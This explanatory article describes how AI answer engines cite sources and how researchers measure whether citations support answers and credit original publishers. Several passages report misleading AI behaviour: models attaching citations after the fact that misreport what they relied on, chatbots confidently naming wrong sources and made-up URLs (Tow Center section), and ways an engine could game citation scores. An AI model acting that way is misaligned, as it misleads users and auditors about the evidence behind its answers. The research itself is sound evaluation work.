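# Training and testing AI answer engines to credit and link to their sources

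## How answer engines use sources, and what crediting them can mean

An answer engine searches for sources and writes an answer, which appears above a list of links or replaces it. Examples include ChatGPT search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above many of Google's search results. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, and *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) puts their audience at more than two billion users a month.

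Answer engines write their answers from pages that other people made. A traditional search engine sends users to those pages, and many publishers depend on the visits for income. An answer engine may leave users with no reason to visit. When the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight such tools, its account in the Columbia Journalism Review described them as repackaging information and cutting off traffic to the original sources. The engines do show citations, which link a statement in the answer to a particular page. But a demand that an engine "credit its sources" can mean that the cited page should support the statement or that readers should reach the publisher's site, and an engine can achieve either without the other.

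### One question, from query to click

When a person asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, an example from Google's guide for site owners, the system must first determine whether to search. Developers who build on Gemini, Google's family of models, can give the model Google Search as a tool, but the model may answer without using it, in which case Google returns no sources. Google shows an AI Overview only when its systems determine that a summary adds something to the ordinary results.

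If the engine searches, it takes the ranked results for the query as typed and may also run further searches, which Google calls query fan-out. For a question about a weedy lawn, these might cover the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and prevention. A page can therefore be used in the answer because it matched a search that the user never typed.

Next the engine extracts usable text from the pages. It fetches each one, strips out menus and other clutter, and fits the rest into the amount of text the model can read at once. Pages drop out at every step. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, compared 949 pairs of pages that came up for the same query, where the engine cited one and not the other, and used a language model to classify the reasons. In about 24% of the pairs, the uncited page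 had a technical problem, such as text that loaded only through a script. In 65.5%, it lacked what the query needed, for example because it gave British tax dates when the question was about the American deadline. The remaining pages presented the right information badly or were passed over for reasons outside the page, such as the model's tendency to cite a better-known source with the same facts. These labels are uncertain because one model inferred the reasons for another's choices, though human annotators agreed with 84% of a sample. If they are roughly right, most of the uncited pages did not deserve credit, and citing every retrieved page would not make an engine fairer.

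Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews & AI Mode*, reproduces Google's account of how the model writes the answer once pages are ranked. The model receives snippets, short extracts from the ranked pages, and writes the response from the results it has found. It then cites and links to pages that support the response, which Google calls corroboration. The format that Google documents for developers maps each stretch of the answer, marked by character positions, to one or more pages. In Google's example, about the 2024 European football championship, the sentence naming Spain as winner maps to Al Jazeera, and the next sentence maps to both Al Jazeera and UEFA.

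How much of this reaches the user depends on product design. Google tells developers they have complete control over how to display sources. On its own search pages, Google chooses among small link icons inside the text, grouped cards and expandable carousels, weighing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a varied set of sources. *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced changes to these displays in May 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search*, the changes included more links beside the text they support and previews of linked pages on desktop computers. In the large majority of cases, users do not click the links.

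### Three ways to place a citation

A model can write its citations as it generates an answer. For example, it can write a sentence about mowing height and, immediately after it, the marker for the page on mowing. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a local decision that depends on the text so far and the evidence available to the model.

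Other systems choose the passages first. They select extracts or draft a plan for the answer, then write each sentence from its passage. Saxena and colleagues count planning methods as a kind of citing while writing. That is right about when the marker appears, but planning methods also put the evidence in place before the claim is written. This gives a model less opportunity to write what it already had from training and look for backing later, although it can still write from memory with a passage in view.

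A system can also draft the answer without citations, then search for a page to cite in support of each sentence. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) regard such citations as unfaithful by design, because they do not reflect how the model arrived at the answer.

Matching afterwards nevertheless did well when Saxena and colleagues compared it with citing while writing, mostly on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On ALCE, a benchmark of open-ended questions, the advanced method for matching afterwards recovered 75% of the reference citations, and the advanced method for citing while writing recovered 37%. On the fact-checking set FEVER, citing while writing scored higher on correctness, 94% against 75%, but covered only 27% of the reference citations. (Those figures are hard to square with each other. The paper defines correctness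 partly by recall, and recall that low should have dragged it down.)

Saxena and colleagues recommend that high-stakes work default to matching sources to an answer after it is written. This is reasonable if the aim is to give readers a page to check each claim against, but it doesn't show them where the answer came from. Google's term "corroboration" implies only that readers can check the answer against a page. Rijo adds that Google's models identify further supporting pages while they generate the response, so some of the linked pages may support an answer they had little influence on.

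### What the model learned in training

Before anyone asks about the lawn, the model has been trained on many pages about weeds. Each page slightly changes the same billions of numbers, the model's parameters, without leaving a record of which page contributed what. Even with such a record, a common fact would trace back to thousands of pages. When models without retrieval give sources, they often invent them. Wallat and colleagues note that early versions of ChatGPT commonly produced broken links and made-up titles and authors.

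Researchers have mostly not worked on tracing what a model learned in training back to its sources. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on tying generated text to evidence. It counted 126 approaches that bring in outside sources when the model answers and 25 that rely on what the model's parameters hold, and most of those 25 only evaluated what existing models already do. When a model repeats distinctive wording, someone who has the training text can search it for a match. But most of what a model has learned has no page to link to, so crediting sources depends mainly on grounding, which means giving the model retrieved pages to base its answer on when a question is asked.

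A model grounded in retrieved sources can still draw on its training data. Liu, who led a study of four early answer engines, told Stanford's institute for human-centered AI that it was unclear how often the models relied on what they had retrieved and how often they produced content of their own.

### Eight properties that can come apart

"Credits its sources" can mean at least eight things, and a tester can check each separately. In the table, "the public" means people who never asked the question but depend on what producers can afford to publish.

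| Property | Who gains | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The link works | User and producer | Model; product design, where software checks links before display |
| The page supports the statement | User | Model |
| Every statement that needs support has it | User; the public, which meets fewer unsourced claims | Model |
| The credit goes to the original and not a copy | Producer; the public, if credit helps to pay for original work | Product design, through the pages its search returns; then the model |
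| The pages that the engine used get credit | Producer | Model; product design, where it limits the number of links |
| The citation reflects what the model relied on | User, producer and outside auditors | Model; product design, through the way it places citations |
| The link is visible | User and producer | Product design |
| Users follow the link | Producer; the public; the user, when the answer is wrong or thin | User, under the influence of design |

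A citation can link to a working, relevant page that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports from web searches, then fetched the pages the models cited. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, and 93.7% of its citations led to a page on the right topic, but only 47.7% led to a page that supported the facts cited. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of factual support, at 76.8%. These models date from early 2026 or before, and the scoring was strict: a citation at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it, and doubtful cases counted as failures. The strict scoring may explain part of the gap between relevance and factual support, but probably not all of it.

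An answer can also leave its most important claim uncited even when all its citations are sound. Wallat and colleagues describe a user who asked how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer attached five citation markers to the words "novel" and "the choice" but none to "three months", which was all the user had asked for. Citation precision (the share of citations that support their statement) could be perfect here while citation recall (the share of statements needing support that have it) is poor.

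A cited source can also support a statement without being where the information originated. Suppose a university finds in a field trial that taller grass halves the weeds, and a gardening site rewrites the press release. A citation to the gardening site fully supports the statement but gives the university no credit. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center, quoted by Search Engine Land, listed misleading attributions to syndicated content among the patterns they saw across chatbots. The user loses less than the original producer, although a copy may drop a caveat or miss a later correction. Better training can fix only part of this problem, because a model cannot cite an original that the search didn't return.

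Or suppose the engine takes its herbicide advice from one page and its mowing advice from another, then cites only the mowing page because it covers both topics. The cited page supports every statement, but the producer of the herbicide page gets no credit. The Social Science Research Council's *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) uses about 14,000 conversations to estimate the size of this attribution gap, the difference between the relevant pages an engine read and those it credited.

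Engines also cite pages whose content barely appears in the answer. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, 2026) scored each cited page's influence by how often and how early the answer referred to it, how many paragraphs it covered and how much wording it shared with the answer. Perplexity cited an average of 16.35 sources per prompt and ChatGPT 6.88, but mean influence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 for Perplexity's sources and 0.271 for ChatGPT's. Some of that difference arises because a source cited alongside fifteen others will usually cover fewer paragraphs. The score also measures resemblance, and a page may resemble an answer because both repeat common knowledge.

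### A page that supports the answer and a page the model used

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful when the model retrieved the page, the page supports the statement, and the page had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, a model answers "Berlin" to a question about the capital of Germany and cites a page that states exactly that. The model may have taken the answer from the page, or it may have learned the answer in training and attached a page that agreed, which they call post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases. Post-rationalization is visible only when it produces a bad citation, as when the model cites a page on Berlin's nightlife because the page contains the word "Berlin".

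A reader who wants to check the capital of Germany can use either citation. The difference matters more in law or medicine, where the source may be too technical for the reader to check, so the reader trusts the answer because it has a citation. The citation suggests that the answer is based on the evidence and would have changed if the evidence had been different. For producers, a post-rationalized citation may credit a different page from the one the answer came from.

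Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for this habit by altering the passages a model could cite. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer questions from five passages, with one citation at the end of each sentence. They then copied four words of a sentence from the answer into a passage that the model had not cited for it, and ran the question again. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article on Ledger. When they added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the Ledger article was still among the passages. Citations moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three question sets built from Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set built from other web text. Without the added words, the rate was zero apart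 from a few records with repeated sentences.

Khan and Bhuyan's experiment measures how often planting a few matching words can pull a citation away from the passage that supports it. They conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary citations, with nothing planted, misreport what the model used. That rate could be higher or lower.

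van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, went inside a model instead. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and swapped internal signals between the two runs to see which of them changed its tendency to open a citation. Signals that match a name in the question to the same name in the document, such as "Uganda", had a strong effect. The model's internal representation of the answer, at the point where it writes the answer, was not among the most decisive. The decision to cite can thus run alongside the production of the answer without depending on it. This is one small model on single-fact questions, and large commercial engines may behave differently. The difficulty for testers is general, however. A single answer cannot show what the model relied on, so a tester has to rerun the model on altered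 pages or open it up, and outsiders can rarely do either with a commercial engine.

### Links that people see and links that people follow

An answer engine can faithfully cite the right original source and still put the citation behind an icon that nobody opens. A marker at the end of the sentence on mowing lets the reader check that sentence, but if the same page appears only in a carousel under the answer, the reader has to guess which sentence it supports. Schreieder and colleagues point out that verbatim quotes and highlighting go further than markers because they show the reader which words in the source support the claim.

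Even a prominent link does not guarantee a referral, which is a visit that comes from the link. A user who only wanted to know how high to set the mower has the answer and may reasonably stop there. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* tells users to click the links and to check important information in more than one place, but an analysis that Tian and colleagues cite found that 1% of users who saw an AI summary clicked a source in it. A model can mention what the page covers that the answer leaves out, and a designer can put the link where people look, but the user decides whether to visit.

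## Testing whether citations support the answer

Few readers open the cited pages, so someone else has to check whether those pages support the answer. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) describes a way to do this by hand and defines two scores, citation recall and citation precision, which later tests have mostly kept or adapted.

### From an answer to a score

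The tester first splits the answer into statements. Liu and colleagues used whole sentences, because linguists have no clear definition of a smaller unit such as a claim. The tester then removes the few statements that need no support, such as questions to the user, commands and the system's remarks about itself. Any statement about the outside world needs a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what one reader finds obvious may be new to another.

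Next the tester opens each cited page and grades how well it supports the statement that cites it. The page gives full support if it backs everything in the statement, partial support if it backs some of it, and no support if it backs none. The tester can check this by asking whether it would be true to say "according to this page" before the statement. The tester reads each statement in context, since the meaning of "Yes, it is wrong" depends on what the user asked. If a statement has several citations, the tester also judges whether the pages together support all of it.

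The scores follow from these grades:

- **Citation recall** is the number of statements that their citations, taken together, fully support, divided by the number of statements that need support.
- **Citation precision** is (F + P) / N. N is the number of citations in the answer, and F is the number that fully support their statement on their own. P is the number of partly supporting citations that earn credit, which they do only when the pages together fully support the statement and no single page does so alone.

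The rule for P doesn't penalize an engine for combining sources. In Liu and colleagues' example, a sentence states that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. Both citations count. If the engine added a third page that covered both benefits, the first two would stop counting, although they would be just as useful to the reader.

Suppose an engine answers the question about the weedy lawn in 12 sentences. In one it asks whether the user would like a mowing schedule, and in another it says that it cannot see the lawn. The other 10 are statements that need support. Five of them have one citation each, to a page that fully supports them. In a sixth, the engine states that taller grass shades out weeds and keeps the soil moist, and it cites one page for each half. Two more have one citation each, but one of those pages is about a different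 herbicide and the other supports only half of the sentence. The last two have no citation.

Citations fully support 6 of the 10 statements, so recall is 60%. Of the 9 citations, 7 count (5 that support a statement alone and 2 that do so jointly), so precision is 78%. Liu and colleagues also combine the two scores into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 68% here. The page that supports only half a sentence gets no credit in either score, just like the page about the wrong herbicide.

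### The 2023 audit

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four engines in February and March 2023. The queries included old Google searches, questions that Reddit users had posted minutes earlier, and essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four trained annotators graded the answers and also rated each one's usefulness from 1 to 5 before seeing its citations.

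| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

Average recall was 51.5% and average precision 74.5%. YouChat, which rarely cited anything, lowered the recall average considerably; the other three engines averaged 65%. The audit excluded ChatGPT and Google's Bard because neither gave in-line citations at the time. Recall was also higher for search queries with a short factual answer (63.4%) than for the All Souls essay questions (44.3%), which few web pages answer directly.

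The engines with more precise citations gave answers that people found less useful, with a correlation of −0.96. That correlation comes from only four engines, whose usefulness ratings differ by less than a third of a point. The explanation for it is more persuasive. Engines whose sentences stayed closer to the wording of the cited page had higher precision, since copied text nearly always matches its source. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat closely paraphrased two pages about biological evolution. Both citations were rated as fully supporting its sentences, but the response did not answer the question.

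### Raising the scores without helping the reader

If the engine in the lawn example deleted the four sentences that lack full support, recall and precision would both rise to 100%. But the user would be worse off if one of those sentences warned that the herbicide is poisonous to dogs.

It could also split each of the six supported sentences in two and repeat the citations. Then 12 of 16 statements would have full support and 12 of 14 citations would count. Recall would rise from 60% to 75% and precision from 78% to 86%, with no new information or evidence in the answer.

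Rewording a claim can also keep it from counting against recall. The annotation guidelines that Liu and colleagues used exempt commands, on the ground that they contain nothing to verify, and sentences about "I". An engine could therefore turn "Spraying in May kills most weeds" into "Spray in May", or put "I believe" in front of the original sentence. Advice on lawns, cooking or medicine consists largely of commands, so testers who use such questions should count each instruction as a claim that it works.

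Precision is even easier to raise by itself. Dropping the two failed citations raises it to 100% and leaves recall at 60%, but the reader loses a page that supported half a sentence. If each of the five sentences with one citation instead gets a second page that repeats the same fact, precision rises to 86%. Adding pages indiscriminately can raise recall, because together they are more likely to support the whole statement, but precision would then usually fall, so in that case the two scores check each other. Neither score measures whether the answer addressed the question.

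### From annotators to judge models

Liu and colleagues' annotators needed about four minutes per answer, which is too slow and expensive for testing every new version of a model. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the grading in their benchmark, ALCE. They used an entailment model, which is trained to decide whether one text establishes another. For recall, a sentence scores 1 if the model finds that the passages it cites, joined together, support it, and 0 otherwise. For precision, a citation fails if its passage doesn't support the sentence alone and the other cited passages still support it when that passage is removed. If the passages together don't support the sentence, all its citations fail.

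ALCE uses fixed collections of text cut into 100-word passages, so the entailment model never has to process a long web page. It also scores fluency and correctness, and Gao and colleagues showed why these scores are needed by testing two simple systems. One returned the top search result as its answer and cited it, and the other returned only the result's first two sentences. Both got almost perfect citation scores, but the first failed on fluency because of its unnatural length, and the second failed on correctness because it covered too little of the answer.

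The entailment model agreed with human grades 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. Precision was harder partly because the model gives only yes or no and has no way to mark partial support. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes the same weakness in sentences that make several claims. If one passage supports the whole sentence and another supports only one claim in it, ALCE marks the second as redundant, although a careful writer might well cite both.

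Averaged over many answers, ALCE's automatic scores were close to human scores. On one question set, ChatGPT's recall was 75.3% by the automatic measure and 74.7% by the human one. But when Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall, the automatic score rose by 8.6 points and the human score by only 4.6. Nearly half of the apparent improvement was therefore missing from the human scores, even though choosing among four answers optimizes for the automatic score much less strongly than training a model on it would.

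Most testers now use a judge model, a general language model with written grading instructions. It can read a whole page and distinguish several degrees of support. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) compared how a judge and two people graded 70 pairs of clinical claims and quotations as full, partial or no support. The judge agreed with one person on 91.4% of pairs and with the other on 88.6%, and the two people agreed with each other on 91.4%. On that material, a judge is about as good as another annotator. However, whenever the judge disagreed with either person, it gave the lower grade, so its scores would understate how often the quotations supported the claims.

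Judge models differ in how strict they are. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) found that its judge models agreed with one annotator 80.4% to 90.2% of the time. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 of 102 claims that the annotator accepted, while Grok 4.1 Fast tended to be lenient. Liu and colleagues' human annotators gave the same verdict on a citation 82% of the time, so a judge that matched one of them much more often than that would be matching that person's habits.

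A judge's errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In *LLMpedia* (2026), a human expert reviewed 99 claims that a judge had labeled as supported, refuted or insufficient evidence, with 33 in each group. The expert's totals were 37, 24 and 38. The share of supported claims changed little, but the judge had often mistaken a page that didn't mention a claim for one that contradicted it.

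A judge's errors don't cancel out if they mostly go in the same direction. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) had two judges grade the same 4,649 citations in answers to biomedical research questions. One marked 15.9% of the cited papers as not supporting the claim, and the other marked 10.6%. If different testers grade two engines, a five-point difference between the engines could therefore come entirely from the choice of judge.

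### DeepTRACE and the cost of reading more

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues used a judge model to evaluate public answer engines and deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. They asked these systems 303 questions, 168 on matters of public debate and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. They reported results as of August 27, 2025.

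For each answer, they built two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every listed source. One grid records which sources each statement cites. The other records which sources the judge found to support each statement, whether or not the answer cites them. Comparing the grids reveals available support that the engine attached to the wrong statement or left out, which recall and precision miss. Their "citation accuracy" is the share of citations that also appear in the support grid, which is close to precision. They call a relevant statement unsupported only if no listed source backs it, so a statement with a bad citation can still count as supported.

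Among the ordinary answer engines, citation accuracy ranged from 39.8% for GPT-4.5 to 68.3% for You.com. For GPT-4.5, 47.0% of relevant statements were not supported by any listed source, compared with 23.1% for Bing. The research agents varied far more in their share of unsupported statements, which was 12.5% for GPT-5's agent and 97.5% for Perplexity's. Citation accuracy was 79.1% for GPT-5's agent and 58.0% for Perplexity's.

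These figures may be unreliable. The judge's verdicts on support had a correlation of only 0.62 with human verdicts. For three of the seven GPT-5 and research configurations, the share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported ones add up to exactly 100%, although they are meant to measure different things. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the discussion. The safest conclusion is that long reports with many sources can still be badly supported.

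Onweller and colleagues tested that point by changing how many searches and other tool calls a model could make for each report. With 2 calls, 79% of GPT-5.4's citations led to a page that supported the facts, but with 150 calls only 17% did. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80% to 58%. More than 92% of links still worked and were on topic, so a reader who only glanced at the sources would not have noticed the decline. Onweller and colleagues attribute it to information overload. They say the models kept finding suitable pages but became worse at matching each fact to the page that contained it.

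### Measurements of 2026 models

The largest recent test, *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), covers ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. The researchers gave each model 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, between March 26 and April 9, 2026. A judge model then graded 761,495 citations on a five-level scale. On 200 of those citations, agreement between its grades and the majority view of three people had a kappa of 0.858.

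Overall, 30.6% of citations failed, meaning the cited page gave at best tangential evidence for the text. In most failures, the page supported none of it. The failure rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9% for the worst model. Even a low rate affects many users, because one answer contains many citations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 12.7 citations per answer, so although 13.1% of its citations failed, 62.9% of its answers contained at least one failure.

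The ranking of companies is less reliable than the overall failure rate because Seo and colleagues did not test every company the same way. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they checked the two sentences before each citation marker against the page, so a citation could fail because of a neighbouring sentence it was never meant to support. For Anthropic, they checked the "cited_text" field. If that field holds words quoted from the page rather than the model's own sentence, a match is almost guaranteed, and Anthropic's low failure rates would be weak evidence that its citations support its answers. Comparisons within a company avoid this problem. Perplexity's reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, failed on 18.0% of citations, against 34.1% for its standard model, and gave half as many citations.

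In 2023, ChatGPT and Google's chatbot gave no in-line citations, whereas 93% of the answers that Seo and colleagues collected more recently had at least one. Most links work, but 2.1% to 15.5% of citations, depending on the model, led to pages that no longer existed.

It is much less clear that citations have become more likely to support the text. Precision averaged 74.5% in 2023, and 69.4% of citations passed in 2026. The later questions were chosen to require expertise, and a judge model graded the citations, but the pass mark was lower because a citation passed even if the answer presented a cautious finding as certain. These results don't show a decline, but citation support has not improved as obviously as other abilities have over three years of better models. The change in recall is even harder to judge because Seo and colleagues and Onweller and colleagues graded only the citations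 that models gave, not the statements left uncited.

### Hard cases

Testers can't read some cited pages, because the pages are behind a paywall, block automated visitors or have disappeared. Liu and colleagues gave annotators a separate option for such pages, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left out the roughly 15% of addresses they couldn't read, and Onweller and colleagues counted an inaccessible page as a broken link. The choice affects the score, so a tester can report the range of possible scores. If the lawn answer had a tenth citation, to a paywalled journal article, its precision would be 78% if the tester left that citation out, 70% if the tester counted it as a failure and 80% if the article did support its sentence.

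Seo and colleagues could not retrieve the pages behind 468,101 citations, more than a third of the total. The overall failure rate would be about 19% if all of those citations had passed and 57% if all had failed. Neither extreme is likely, but the missing pages were not a random sample, since retrieval failed for 68% of forum and question-and-answer pages and only 20% of news pages.

An engine may have read a page before its owner edited or removed it. One model in Seo and colleagues' test cited the Fifth National Climate Assessment, an authoritative American report, at a government address that had been shut down months earlier. The link is useless to the user whether the model misread the page or the page changed. To tell which happened, the tester has to save a copy of the page when the answer appears, and even that copy may differ from an older version in the engine's index.

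A judge also needs an option for cases it can't decide. Under the grading instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), it can return a verdict of "insufficient material", and failing to obtain a page doesn't count as evidence of contradiction. The instructions also separate whether the cited page supports the claim from whether the claim is true, which graders tend to merge. If the cited page doesn't support a claim but another source proves it, the claim passes and the original citation fails. Liu and colleagues likewise distinguish verifiability from factuality, since a page that is wrong can fully support a false statement.

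**Partial support.** In OpenBioRQ, the first judge found that 37.4% of citations fully supported their claim and 46.7% partly did. The same citations would score 37% under a rule that demands full support and 84% under one that accepts partial support, so a score means little unless the rule is given. Splitting sentences into single claims reduces the problem, because a page that supports half a sentence then supports one claim fully and the other not at all. Even a single claim can be partly supported, as when a page reports that a treatment worked in mice but the answer says only that it worked. Liu and colleagues' definition of partial support also doesn't distinguish a page that is silent on half the statement from one that contradicts that half.

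**Common knowledge.** Liu and colleagues wanted a source even for "The sky is blue". Other testers are more selective. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), for example, first uses a model to classify which sentences need a citation and discards the rest. If two of the four unsupported sentences about the lawn stated that grass needs light and water, exempting them would raise recall from 60% to 75% with no change to the answer. A strict rule pushes engines to clutter answers with citations nobody wants, but under a looser one the classifier may exempt a false claim because it sounds familiar. The strict rule is the better default where an error could hurt someone.

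A report that combines several sources can draw a conclusion that goes too far, even though each citation may support part of it. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. In their example, a report concluded that one way of generating images looked more promising than the Stable Diffusion approach, and cited the paper on a system called Emu3. People did prefer Emu3's images to those of a Stable Diffusion model, but a table in the same paper showed Emu3 scoring lower on a standard benchmark. A tester who looked only for supporting evidence would stop at the preference result and miss the table.

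Singha Roy and colleagues therefore have one model search every page the report cites for evidence supporting a conclusion, and another look for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge then compares the conclusion with all the evidence found and grades the smoothing from 1 (none) to 5. A grade of 3 or more means that the conclusion is materially stronger than the evidence. Across four sets of research questions, 25–27% of conclusions from GPT Sol 5.6 received a 3 or more, compared with 45–54% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% from Gemini Deep Research. The absolute rates may be too high, because a model looking for exceptions will usually find some, but that can't easily explain the differences between the systems.

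The same test recorded which of the cited pages a model had opened. GPT Luna 5.6 smoothed about as little as Sol but opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

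## Testing whether the right source gets the credit

If an answer engine cited a gardening site that had rewritten a university's press release, the citation would pass any test of whether the cited page supports the claim. To see that the university should have been credited, the tester has to find out where the claim first appeared. Only a record of the pages the engine read can show whether it read the press release but didn't cite it.

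Researchers have used three kinds of test. Some start with an article they already have and check whether the engine credits it. Others collect the pages an engine cites and sort them by type, looking for copies or machine-written text. A few have compared the pages an engine read with the pages it cited.

### Starting from a known article

In February 2025, the Tow Center ran a simple test of whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a news excerpt. It published the results the following month in CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers randomly chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied an excerpt from each article. They gave every excerpt to each tool and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the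 first three results.

The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. Few of the wrong answers came with a warning. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, but it signaled doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. Only Microsoft's Copilot declined more queries than it answered. Some tools named the right article but made up its URL. Across Grok 3's 200 responses, 154 citations led to error pages.

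In this design the tester knows the right answer in advance, so nobody has to judge which source deserved the credit. But people rarely paste a paragraph into a chatbot and ask who published it. They ask about an event, and the engine cites pages it has just found. In the Tow Center's test, the tool had to find one exact passage, which is hard for a search that matches meaning rather than wording. Many of the errors were probably failures to find the article, so the 60% figure is not an estimate of how often everyday answers credit the wrong source.

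The sample also included publishers that block some of the tools through robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated visitors may fetch. When a tool may not read an article, its best response is that it can't answer. The Tow Center ran each query only once, although the same tool may answer differently the next time.

When the tools couldn't find the source, they usually named one anyway, and this is the result most likely to carry over to ordinary use. The test also gives some evidence on whether licensing deals help. Hearst, which owns the San Francisco Chronicle, had a content partnership with OpenAI, yet ChatGPT identified only one of the ten Chronicle excerpts and gave no link for it. Time had deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity and was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately. Ten excerpts per publisher are too few to measure the effect of a deal, but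 the Chronicle result shows that a deal doesn't guarantee correct identification or a link.

### Everyday news questions

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran a test closer to normal use. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. Professional journalists graded more than 3,000 responses on criteria including accuracy and sourcing, according to ASIS's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

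AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and a serious sourcing problem in 31%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, mainly because of poor sourcing. BBC/EBU reported some improvement since an earlier study by the BBC alone, but warned that the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

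The 31% figure combines missing, misleading and incorrect attribution. An answer with no sources counts the same as one that credits the wrong newspaper, so the figure doesn't measure how often the wrong source got the credit. The toolkit that the BBC and EBU published alongside the study makes finer distinctions and treats incorrect attribution of secondary or syndicated content as a separate error type.

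Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked chatbots questions based on known news articles. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they collected that day's articles from six regional BBC services, each in a different language. A model turned the articles into multiple-choice questions, 25 per service per day and 2,100 in total. Six chatbots with web search were told to cite whatever they consulted, and each answered every question. Overall, 88.1% of the answers were correct, and 84.7% to 98.3% of responses cited at least one page, depending on the chatbot.

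Every question came from a BBC article, but the chatbots mostly cited other sources. They had usually found the same facts in another outlet. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Google's two Gemini models returned redirect links that the researchers couldn't resolve automatically, so a count for them would be unreliable.

The BBC uses robots.txt to keep AI crawlers out and has threatened Perplexity with legal action for taking its content, so a company that respects the BBC's wishes will rarely cite it. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that Grok 4's higher rate may come from more permissive crawling. Grok 4 may therefore have scored best of the six engines because it respected the publisher's wishes least. A tester who wants to score credit fairly has to record which originals each engine was allowed to read.

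Some facts in the BBC's articles also originated elsewhere. One question asked how many detainees with links to ISIS had moved from Syria to Iraq, according to spokesperson Saad Maan. An engine that cited the official statement, or an Iraqi agency that published it first, would be closer to the origin than one that cited the BBC. So the share of answers that cite the BBC measures how often engines credited the article behind the question, which isn't quite the same as how often they credited the right source.

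Using a similar source instead of the right one can also change the answer, which can harm users as well as publishers. A BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, while English-language maritime reports put the figure at 10–12%. When asked in Hindi, chatbots found the English reports and gave the higher number. Suzgun and colleagues attributed 32.7% of the 1,497 errors to this pattern, in which the chatbot finds a page on the right topic with different details. Accuracy was 79% on the Hindi questions and 89–91% on those in other languages. On the Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi outlet. All the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have biased the searches toward English pages.

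Suzgun and colleagues asked quiz-like questions. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) instead asked open questions about the topics of 140 Canadian news articles from February 2026, without mentioning the outlet or requesting sources. They used the cheaper models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with web search on. Of the responses, 52% linked to at least one Canadian news site and 28% named a Canadian source in the text. ChatGPT named a Canadian source in 54% of its responses, but no model named the outlet that published the article behind the question in more than 16% of its responses. Depending on the model, between 54% and 81% of responses included enough of the article's own reporting that a reader might not feel a need to open it. A language model did part of the grading.

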